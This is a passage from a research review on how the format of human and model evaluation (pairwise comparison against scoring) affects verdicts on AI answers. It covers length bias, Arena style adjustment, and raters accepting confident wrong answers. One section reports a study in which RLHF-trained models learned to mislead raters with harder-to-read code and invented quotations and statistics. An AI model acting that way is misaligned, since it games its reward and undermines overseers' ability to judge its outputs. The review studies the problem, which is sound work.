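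Tang and colleagues studied the criterion closest to correctness, whether a summary is faithful to its source article. Workers either scored each summary from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least faithful of four. For one set of news articles, whose summaries contained few errors, the split-halves reliability of the summarising systems' scores was 0.46 with scoring and 0.88 with picking. For another set, whose summaries contained many more errors, both methods were reliable (0.93 with scoring and 0.90 with picking). Seeing summaries together no longer helped when their differences were large enough to notice without comparing them.

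In these studies, agreement could be low about single texts and still be high about which system was better. Steen and Markert's two formats produced the same ranking of the five summary sources for repetition. For coherence, the rankings differed only in the order of two sources that were statistically indistinguishable. Song and colleagues' translators also picked the same systems in every format.

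### Chatbots that differ in one respect

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked whether the best format depends on how two systems differ. They compared one chatbot with three variants of it. One variant lacked a rule that forced replies to be at least 20 tokens long, one was much smaller, and one had no training on dialogue datasets. In the side-by-side formats, crowdworkers chose between two chatbots, either reply by reply or from whole conversations. In the single-chatbot format, they talked to one chatbot, marked each reply as, for example, interesting or not, and then scored the conversation from 1 to 5. To get win rates from these single judgments, the researchers drew judgments at random for both chatbots and counted how often one did better than the other.

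The table shows how often the full chatbot beat each variant. The ranges cover three questions: which chatbot people would rather talk to, which seemed more human, and which was more interesting.

| Advantage of the full chatbot | Replies compared | Conversations compared | Replies judged singly | Conversations scored singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
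| Larger model | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
| Dialogue training | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

The two formats usually give the same winner but different margins. Longer replies helped a chatbot far more in comparisons than in single judgments. Random pairing of noisy scores pulls win rates towards 50%, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the chatbots differed in size or training, single scores for whole conversations did at least as well as comparisons of whole conversations. They fell well behind only when the chatbots differed in reply length. Smith and colleagues think that seeing both chatbots' replies makes the difference in length more obvious, so people who like longer replies can act on it.

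This is the best human evidence so far that raters weigh a surface feature differently in the two formats, and it suggests that the feature sways them less when they score answers one at a time. But the effect isn't purely one of presentation. The longer replies probably said more, since raters who preferred them often gave "information" and "detailed" as reasons. The conversations were also casual, had no correct answers, and used a chatbot from before ChatGPT.

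### The same people in both formats

Having the same people use both formats removes one source of disagreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw two AI answers at once, scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores, so the conflict that Bansal and colleagues found nearly disappeared.

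The study's design produced some of that agreement. Annotators viewed both answers together when scoring them and when choosing between them, and people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will rarely prefer the second. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs where even those varied widely. Even so, when the two helpfulness scores were equal, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. They had no option to call a tie between two valid answers. Their agreement suggests that the choices weren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they were right.

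*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* comes closer to isolating the effect of the format, although it used paintings instead of text. The same experts scored 150 Chinese paintings and compared them in pairs. Agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.80 for rankings from comparisons and 0.70 for rankings from scores, and it remained higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The gain tended to be largest for the most subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

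### Newer model judges

GPT-3.5 was a weak judge, and stronger judges contradict themselves less across formats when the answers clearly differ. Feng and colleagues had thirteen models score answers to 650 questions and also compare them in pairs. When the answers came from six models of varied ability, the answer that GPT-5-Chat scored higher also won the comparison 78% of the time. The rate for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, was 46%. When all the answers to a question came from one capable model, GPT-5-Chat's rate fell to 42%, and the lowest rate among the judges was 20%.

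A judge that always named a winner in both formats would reach 50% agreement by guessing, so ties must explain many of these mismatches. *TrustJudge* (2025) also explicitly counts a pair as inconsistent when the two answers get equal scores but one wins the side-by-side comparison. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), one version of Llama scoring on a five-point scale gave a dataset's preferred answer a strictly higher score only 50% of the time, and another model did so only 17% of the time. The figures were much higher when ties counted as agreement.

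As with people, interpreting these disagreements fairly also requires knowing how often a judge disagrees with itself within a single format. GPT-5-Chat's comparisons changed with the order of the answers in 14% of the easier pairs and 44% of the harder ones. Its scores and comparisons did not match in 22% of the easier pairs and 58% of the harder ones. The two measures treat ties differently, but they suggest that much of the conflict between formats comes from verdicts that are unstable even within one format.

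*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such instability is often a poor measure of a judge's quality, because it is concentrated in the close pairs that matter least for ranking models. This is true for a leaderboard, where a few wrong verdicts between near-equals hardly change the order, but less so for picking the best of 64 answers from one model, where nearly all the choices are close.

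## How much of people's preference in comparisons is length

The longer replies that did so well in Smith and colleagues' comparisons probably also said more. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nearly separated length from quality in a study of practising lawyers, who also scored answers with rubrics.

### Lawyers judging legal work

The study used 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task.

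Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels, which the researchers called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for the levels differed only in how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance they called for. The researchers kept the levels close together so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent answers with good ones as a check, it chose the excellent one only 69% of the time. The tasks have no answer key, so "better" here means written to a higher level.

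The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or made all three possible comparisons, with no option to call a tie. The formats alternated from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

In the comparisons, lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. That answer got the higher rubric score in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the formats is 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. Comparing was also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against 4.7 minutes per rubric score. A lawyer needed three judgments per task in either format, so comparing was quicker for the whole task too.

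### Why pooling widens the gap

Yang and colleagues also pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task to rank the three levels, then measured how well that ranking matched the intended one. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, which looks like a much bigger difference than the one between 66.9% and 54.2%.

With three answers, Spearman's rank correlation can take only a few values. It is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0. An average of 0.908 would result if about four fifths of the tasks were ordered correctly and the rest had one pair of neighbours swapped.

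Pooling the lawyers' judgments turns 66.9% into that result because individual errors cancel out. About 17 lawyers judged each task in each format. If each of them independently chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority would favour it about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, a majority would favour it only about 64% of the time. The actual rankings used Bradley–Terry scores and average rubric totals instead of majority votes, but the results were similar. Depending on which two levels the answers came from, comparisons put the better one first in 83% to 97% of tasks, and rubrics did so in 53% to 60%.

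The high correlation therefore doesn't mean that individual lawyers were accurate or agreed much. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. Two people who each independently picked the better level two times in three would agree about as often.

Pooling also strengthens a shared bias. In all 30 tasks, the excellent answers were the longest on average and the intermediate ones the shortest. If the lawyers had slightly favored longer answers and noticed nothing else, the pooled correlation would still have approached 1 with enough lawyers. More lawyers would not necessarily have fixed the rubric results either, because average scores converge on the order the rubric's items imply, which may not be the intended one.

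### Reversing the lengths

In the original comparisons, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the same AI model generate a new, longer version of the weaker one. The new version had to be longer than the excellent answer by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. The instructions still asked for the lower quality level, and the only addition was a word target.

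Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, all based on pairs they had judged before.

| Pair | Comparisons | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answer's win rate fell by 26.7 percentage points, so the lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker answer slightly more often. With only twelve lawyers, the size of the fall is uncertain (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1 points).

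Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. *L* is the number of percentage points the excellent answer gains from being longer, and *Q* is what it gains from everything else. The model assumes that being shorter costs the excellent answer exactly as much as being longer had helped it:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two win rates gives *L*, and their average minus 50 gives *Q*:

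L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0

The excellent answer originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance, so the model attributes about 66% of that advantage to length. If the two answers were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. The interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, and length's share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

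### How far to trust the 66%

The model adds and subtracts percentages, although percentages can't rise above 100 and effects on them needn't add up. Using the logarithm of the odds instead, as the Bradley–Terry model does, makes little difference and gives length a share of 65%.

A more serious concern is that the reversed difference in length may have had less influence than the original one, because it was equal in words but not in proportion. A 2,000-word answer is twice as long as a 1,000-word answer, but a 3,000-word answer is only one and a half times as long as a 2,000-word answer. If lawyers respond to the difference as a share of the combined length, the reversal had only three fifths of the original effect in this example, and *L* would be 16.7 points and *Q* only 3.7. But the size of the gap made little difference in the original comparisons. The better answer won 64.0% of the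 time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Lawyers may therefore have responded mainly to which answer was longer. If so, the model's symmetry is reasonable.

The model is also accurate only if the new answers differed from the old ones in length alone, which is unlikely. An AI that has to write three times as many words may add useful analysis or padding. If the excellent answer lost 5 points because of new analysis alone, then *L* falls to 10.8 and *Q* rises to 9.5. If padding made the new answers less convincing by the same amount, *L* rises to 15.8 and *Q* falls to 4.5. Length accounts for at least half of the original advantage in both cases, but the 66% figure is imprecise.

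A useful control would have been to generate new versions of the weaker answers at their original length and ask the lawyers to compare again. Any change in the win rate would have come from the new wording or from judging a second time. Yang and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Bias or substance?

The lawyers evidently weren't just choosing the longer answer. Doing so would have meant picking the better answer in 99.3% of the original pairs, but they picked it in about two thirds. The size of the length gap also had little effect, which fits poorly with a strong preference for length. In the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps, the better answer won more often than the 57% the model predicts for answers of equal length, although a gap of 300 words is still noticeable.

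Yang and colleagues suspect that the lawyers' speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. The median difference in length between the two answers was 595 words, which would take most people more than two minutes to read. The lawyers had often read one or both answers in an earlier comparison, but they probably also skimmed. However, they did not choose longer answers more often when they worked faster. They chose the better answer, which was nearly always the longer one, in 64.9% of the faster half of evaluations and 70.8% of the slower half.

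Longer legal work may also be more valuable, because it can cover an exception or a competing interpretation that a shorter answer leaves out. For excellent answers, the AI model's instructions were to include more of this, but also to be concise and not to pad. If the longer answers were more valuable, the lawyers were right to prefer them in the original pairs. They may even have been right after the reversal, if the added words made the "intermediate" answers more useful than the excellent ones.

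The most experienced lawyers' choices give some reason to doubt this. Those with 20 or more years in practice chose the better, longer answer only 55.7% of the time, while those with up to seven years chose it about 74% of the time. If the longer answers had clearly contained more of value, one would expect senior lawyers to notice it at least as often as junior ones. However, the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have had other reasons for preferring brevity.

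The experiment is good evidence that length, or something that came with it, changed many of the lawyers' choices. It doesn't show how many of those choices were mistakes. To find out, experts would have to check what the new answers had added and whether it was correct.

### What the rubric scores can and can't show

The lawyers only compared the reversed pairs, and Yang and colleagues report no rubric scores for those pairs, so the study can't show that rubric scoring resists the influence of length. Rescoring would also have helped show whether the longer answers had more substance, because a longer answer that earned more points would have contained more of what the rubric's authors wanted.

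The original scores are weaker evidence. The rubric scores favoured the better answer 54.2% of the time, and because that answer was nearly always the longer one, they favoured the longer answer about as often. Evidently, neither length nor the intended difference in quality had much net effect on the totals. As with Tripathi and colleagues' model judges, the scores may be steady only because they are insensitive to differences between answers.

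Both answers earned the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric items. When the points differed, the better answer won only slightly more often than it lost. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one on 14.1% of items and fewer on 10.5%.

This is odd, because many rubric items should favour a more thorough answer. In a sample of 84 items, 80% concerned one of the six qualities the researchers varied, mostly completeness. The longer answers apparently added little that the rubrics listed. The extra text may have been valuable in ways the rubric writers didn't foresee, or it may not have been very valuable. Noise may also explain part of the gap between the formats, since under Thurstone's law, comparison has an advantage whenever scoring adds errors of its own.

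The study also didn't test Likert or pass-fail ratings. A lawyer who gives an answer an overall 5 out of 7, instead of checking it for particular points, may be swayed by its length as much as someone comparing two answers. Even the rubric scores weren't fully independent of each other, because each lawyer scored three answers to the same task in a row.

### Model graders on the same answers

Yang and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the original answers in both formats. All eight favoured the better answer more often when they compared answers than when they used the rubrics. The table shows five of the models.

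| Model grader | Better answer chosen in comparisons | Better answer favoured by rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better answer far more often than the lawyers did. It may be better at judging quality, or it may favor long answers more strongly, which would also raise its score because the better answer was almost always the longer one. Yang and colleagues report no length reversal for the model graders, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

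Surface features, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings, predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices best, scoring 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. They scored 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. Because these features also correlated with the answers' intended quality, a high score doesn't prove that a judge relied on them.

With rubrics, four of the five models in the table favoured the weaker answer more often than the better one. GPT-5.4 did so because it deducted more points from better answers. It awarded intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so the totals were almost flat at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, excellent answers outscored intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

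A longer answer has more chances to earn points, but also more chances to include something a rubric penalises, such as an invented fact or irrelevant material. For a model like GPT-5.4, a rubric without penalties might therefore reward length much more than one with them. For the lawyers, though, removing the penalties hardly changed how well their scores matched the intended order.

### How Arena adjusts for length and formatting

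Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has far more human comparisons than any of these experiments, but it doesn't control how long the answers are. It adjusts for length statistically instead. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then behind the site, describes the method. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz))).

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two AI models, *z* is the difference in a style feature, and γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. With several features, each has its own weight. For length, the difference is relative to the total:

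z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Arena then rescales the differences so that the weights of different features are comparable.

The fit estimates the strengths and the weights together. Suppose two AI models win equally often overall, but each wins more often when its answer is longer. The fit attributes that pattern to length. An AI model that wins many comparisons because its answers are long then gets a lower strength than it would in an unadjusted ranking.

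LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 under the site's later name, repeated the analysis with additional terms for emojis and tone.

| Feature | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for such rescaling, an answer one unit longer than that of an equally strong AI model wins about 56% of the time. With the same advantage in headers instead, it would win less than 51% of the time. Formatting seems more important when the equation leaves out length. The weight for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

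LMArena (2025) found the weights fairly stable in votes collected between April and July 2025. The weights may not apply to 2026 AI models or to every kind of question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to the standard Bradley–Terry model for its web search ranking in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

Even a modest preference for longer answers can change an AI model's rank considerably when many models have similar scores. In the 2024 ranking, adjusting for length and formatting moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, but did not change which model ranked first.

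However, the adjustment can't separate a preference for length from a preference for other qualities that come with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps may be both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit for real quality from the ranking. LMSYS therefore wanted to run randomised trials, which would be closer to what Yang and colleagues did with the lawyers.

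Unadjusted figures can exaggerate the effect of tone. In LMArena's data, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but after the adjustment, every weight for tone was below 0.05 in absolute value, far smaller than the weight for length. Much of the raw advantage probably came from the length of the enthusiastic answers or the strength of the AI models that wrote them.

Users of a second platform showed a similar preference for length. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties making up the rest. These are raw win rates, so differences in quality or other unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate waiting with more thorough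 work, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could be the cause.

Both platforms collect only comparisons. Their data show that longer answers do well when people choose between two, but can't show whether length would matter less if people rated each answer separately.

### Length in essay scores

Single ratings of school essays also tend to rise with length. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to argue for or against a statement about teachers. Two trained raters independently scored each essay from 0 to 5, using the scoring guide of the TOEFL, a widely used English test. These scores were holistic, unlike the lawyers' rubric scores.

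The researchers first predicted the scores from the students' English proficiency, reasoning ability, sex, country and time of testing. These factors explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. At the same level of proficiency, an essay that was about 82 words (one standard deviation) longer scored about 0.3 points higher.

That doesn't prove the raters were biased. The measure of proficiency combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing, so it may have missed some of their writing ability. Developing an argument also takes space, and writing more in half an hour may be a sign of fluency. This is the same uncertainty as with the lawyers, although these raters weren't comparing two essays.

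In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. They chose 45 essays that experts had scored 2, 3 or 4, with equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at each score. Then 84 trainee teachers each rated nine of them on the same scale.

The trainees gave longer essays lower scores, averaging 3.11 for short essays, 2.78 for medium ones and 2.70 for long ones. The difference was greatest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that new teachers think of writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more of them. The result also resembles the averaging that Weaver and Garcia found when people judge a package alone, but only loosely, because the trainees had 15 minutes to look over all nine essays before rating any.

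The trainees may not have been biased against length. Expert raters set the standard for equal quality. If they gave long essays too much credit, a long essay with a score of 2 was worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained raters. They conclude that the effect of length depends on who is rating and in what context. Both of their groups gave absolute scores.

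## Whether judging one answer alone stops a confident wrong answer

Unlike the studies of lawyers and school essays, some experiments have used answers that researchers could check for correctness. In most of these experiments, people who judged each answer on its own often accepted wrong answers that sounded confident. This suggests that absolute scoring does not reliably protect raters from presentation.

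### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI answers by adding one of four hidden instructions to the prompt. They told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use simple words; or to use technical language. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

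Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers instructed them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers saw two answers at a time but judged each one separately, so this was still absolute scoring. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model made.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Most that the crowdworkers can have caught |
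|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second, which assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found nearly the most. They marked more errors than usual in the hesitant answers, although the researchers found fewer there. Technical language made little difference to the crowdworkers' verdicts.

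The researchers checked only 300 answers, or about 60 for each instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% are probably 6 and 14 answers. The true error rates may have differed less than these percentages do. But if the true rates were equal, the crowdworkers should have marked the same number of errors in both kinds of answer, and they marked about three times as many in the hesitant ones.

Asking specifically about facts doesn't seem to have kept other impressions from affecting people's judgments. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people first form a general opinion of an answer, which then affects each separate judgment.

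### Hits and false alarms

Raters may pass a wrong answer because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because they can, to a degree, but hesitate to call anything wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes by counting the right answers a rater passes (hits) and the wrong answers the rater passes (false alarms).

The three raters in this invented example each judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

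| Rater | Right answers passed (hits) | Wrong answers passed (false alarms) | Verdicts that are correct | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84 | 50 | 67% | 63% |
| Middling | 69 | 31 | 69% | 69% |
| Strict | 50 | 16 | 67% | 76% |

All three are equally good at telling right from wrong. Their sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from its average, below which a share p of the curve lies. For the lenient rater this is 1 − 0, for the middling one 0.5 − (−0.5), and for the strict one 0 − (−1). The result is 1 each time.

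Yet the strict rater looks best if the only measure is the share of passed answers that are right. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are wrong, the strict rater gives the correct verdict 77% of the time and the lenient one 57%. If 80% are right, the strict rater is correct 57% of the time and the lenient one 77%. A format that only makes people stricter will therefore seem more accurate in a test where most answers are wrong.

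A confident tone can do harm in two ways. If it makes all answers sound equally sure, it has the same effect as lowering the pass mark, and stricter instructions might undo it. If it makes wrong answers sound surer than right ones, d′ falls. For example, a tone that raises the rater's impression of only the wrong answers by half a standard deviation would cut d′ from 1 to 0.5, and changing how strictly the rater judges could not restore it.

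Hosking and colleagues' error rates don't pair the crowdworkers' verdict on each answer with the researchers' verdict, so they can't be used to separate the two kinds of harm. The crowdworkers marked errors in 4% of answers when about 20% contained them, which suggests they were very lenient.

### Raters with a few minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the output of small language models before and after training on human feedback or a stand-in for it. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program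 worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

Raters judged one output at a time in both tasks, although the readers also saw the rival answer without any argument for it. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved more of them. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on people's verdicts on arguments, and another with a reward model based on Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students checked programs.

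| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Change in approvals of wrong outputs | Change in approvals of right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.4 | −0.1 |

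The last two columns are calculated from Wen and colleagues' approval and error rates, assuming correctness stayed the same, and are in percentage points of all outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both rates, while approving one more right output raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. For programs, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work.

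Greater leniency can't explain this, because more lenient raters would also have passed more of the working programs. The raters had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, and in the first row they did worse than chance.

The students took at least as much care with the trained model's programs as with the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on those tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a student wrote for it but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. In the reading task, raters found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing than the untrained model's.

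In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show about training. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that the model could not answer about 87% of the questions, and that the reward model did not receive the passages. Neither model could learn which answers were correct, so training could only improve persuasion. When they restored the text in the version based on Arena votes, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

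The critics didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism doesn't overturn its finding that people judging one output at a time approved most of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages. Better-run training may just produce such answers less often.

### Later studies of single answers

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make may be harder to notice, so it's unclear whether raters would now miss a larger or smaller share.

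In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used pass-fail ratings. Each participant saw eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers recruited school leavers who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers with different kinds of support. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

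| What came with the answer | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Every group passed roughly half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full reasoning did just as well by d′ as those who saw two-sided arguments, and had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. But they passed more answers, both right and wrong. Each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

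Length and tone sway single judgments as well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw one AI answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers varied how long the explanation was and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. More certain wording also raised confidence, but when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

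Likert ratings haven't done noticeably better. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lay people rated medical answers on five-point scales without knowing who had written them. They rated AI answers that a panel of four physicians had classed as low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the panel had marked as "maybe" accurate.

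Two further studies measured whether people adopted an AI system's view, which is related to rating an answer but not the same. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and they don't expect the pattern to hold generally. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that AI assistants were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones.

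A plausible explanation also seems to make model judges more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. The 14 judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) rejected right answers about 11 percentage points less often when they came with an explanation, and rejections of wrong answers fell by a similar amount. Overall accuracy can hide this change, because the additional right answers a judge accepts offset the additional wrong ones. Empty text in the form of an explanation didn't have this effect, so the added length wasn't the cause. But two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were almost equally strict with plausible explanations and empty ones.

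### Wrong answers in side-by-side comparisons

People who compare answers miss errors too. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but short or written in poor English. Crowdworkers saw two answers at a time and picked the better one or called a tie. Twenty annotators with master's degrees, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

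| Kind of answer | Elo rating from crowdworkers | Elo rating from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

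Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score (wins plus half the ties) of 64%. Among crowdworkers, an answer with several major errors would score 58% against a correct but short answer and 51% against a correct but ungrammatical one. Among experts, it would score 31% and 22% against the same two answers. Crowdworkers did favour a correct answer over one with major errors when both had the same length and quality of English, but only by 59% to 41%, compared with 83% to 17% for experts. The expert figures are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

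These errors weren't subtle. One faulty answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. Spotting this takes attention more than specialist knowledge. Seeing a correct answer beside it might not have helped, because two lists of tips can differ without contradicting each other.

Telling crowdworkers to compare the answers only on accuracy didn't help much either. Short answers with several major errors received a rating of 955, and short correct ones received 963.

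The same instruction did help GPT-4 as a judge. When it compared overall quality, it rated answers with major errors (861) above correct but ungrammatical ones (771). When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the correct but ungrammatical answers higher (1018, against 794 for those with major errors).

### Why these results can't rank the formats

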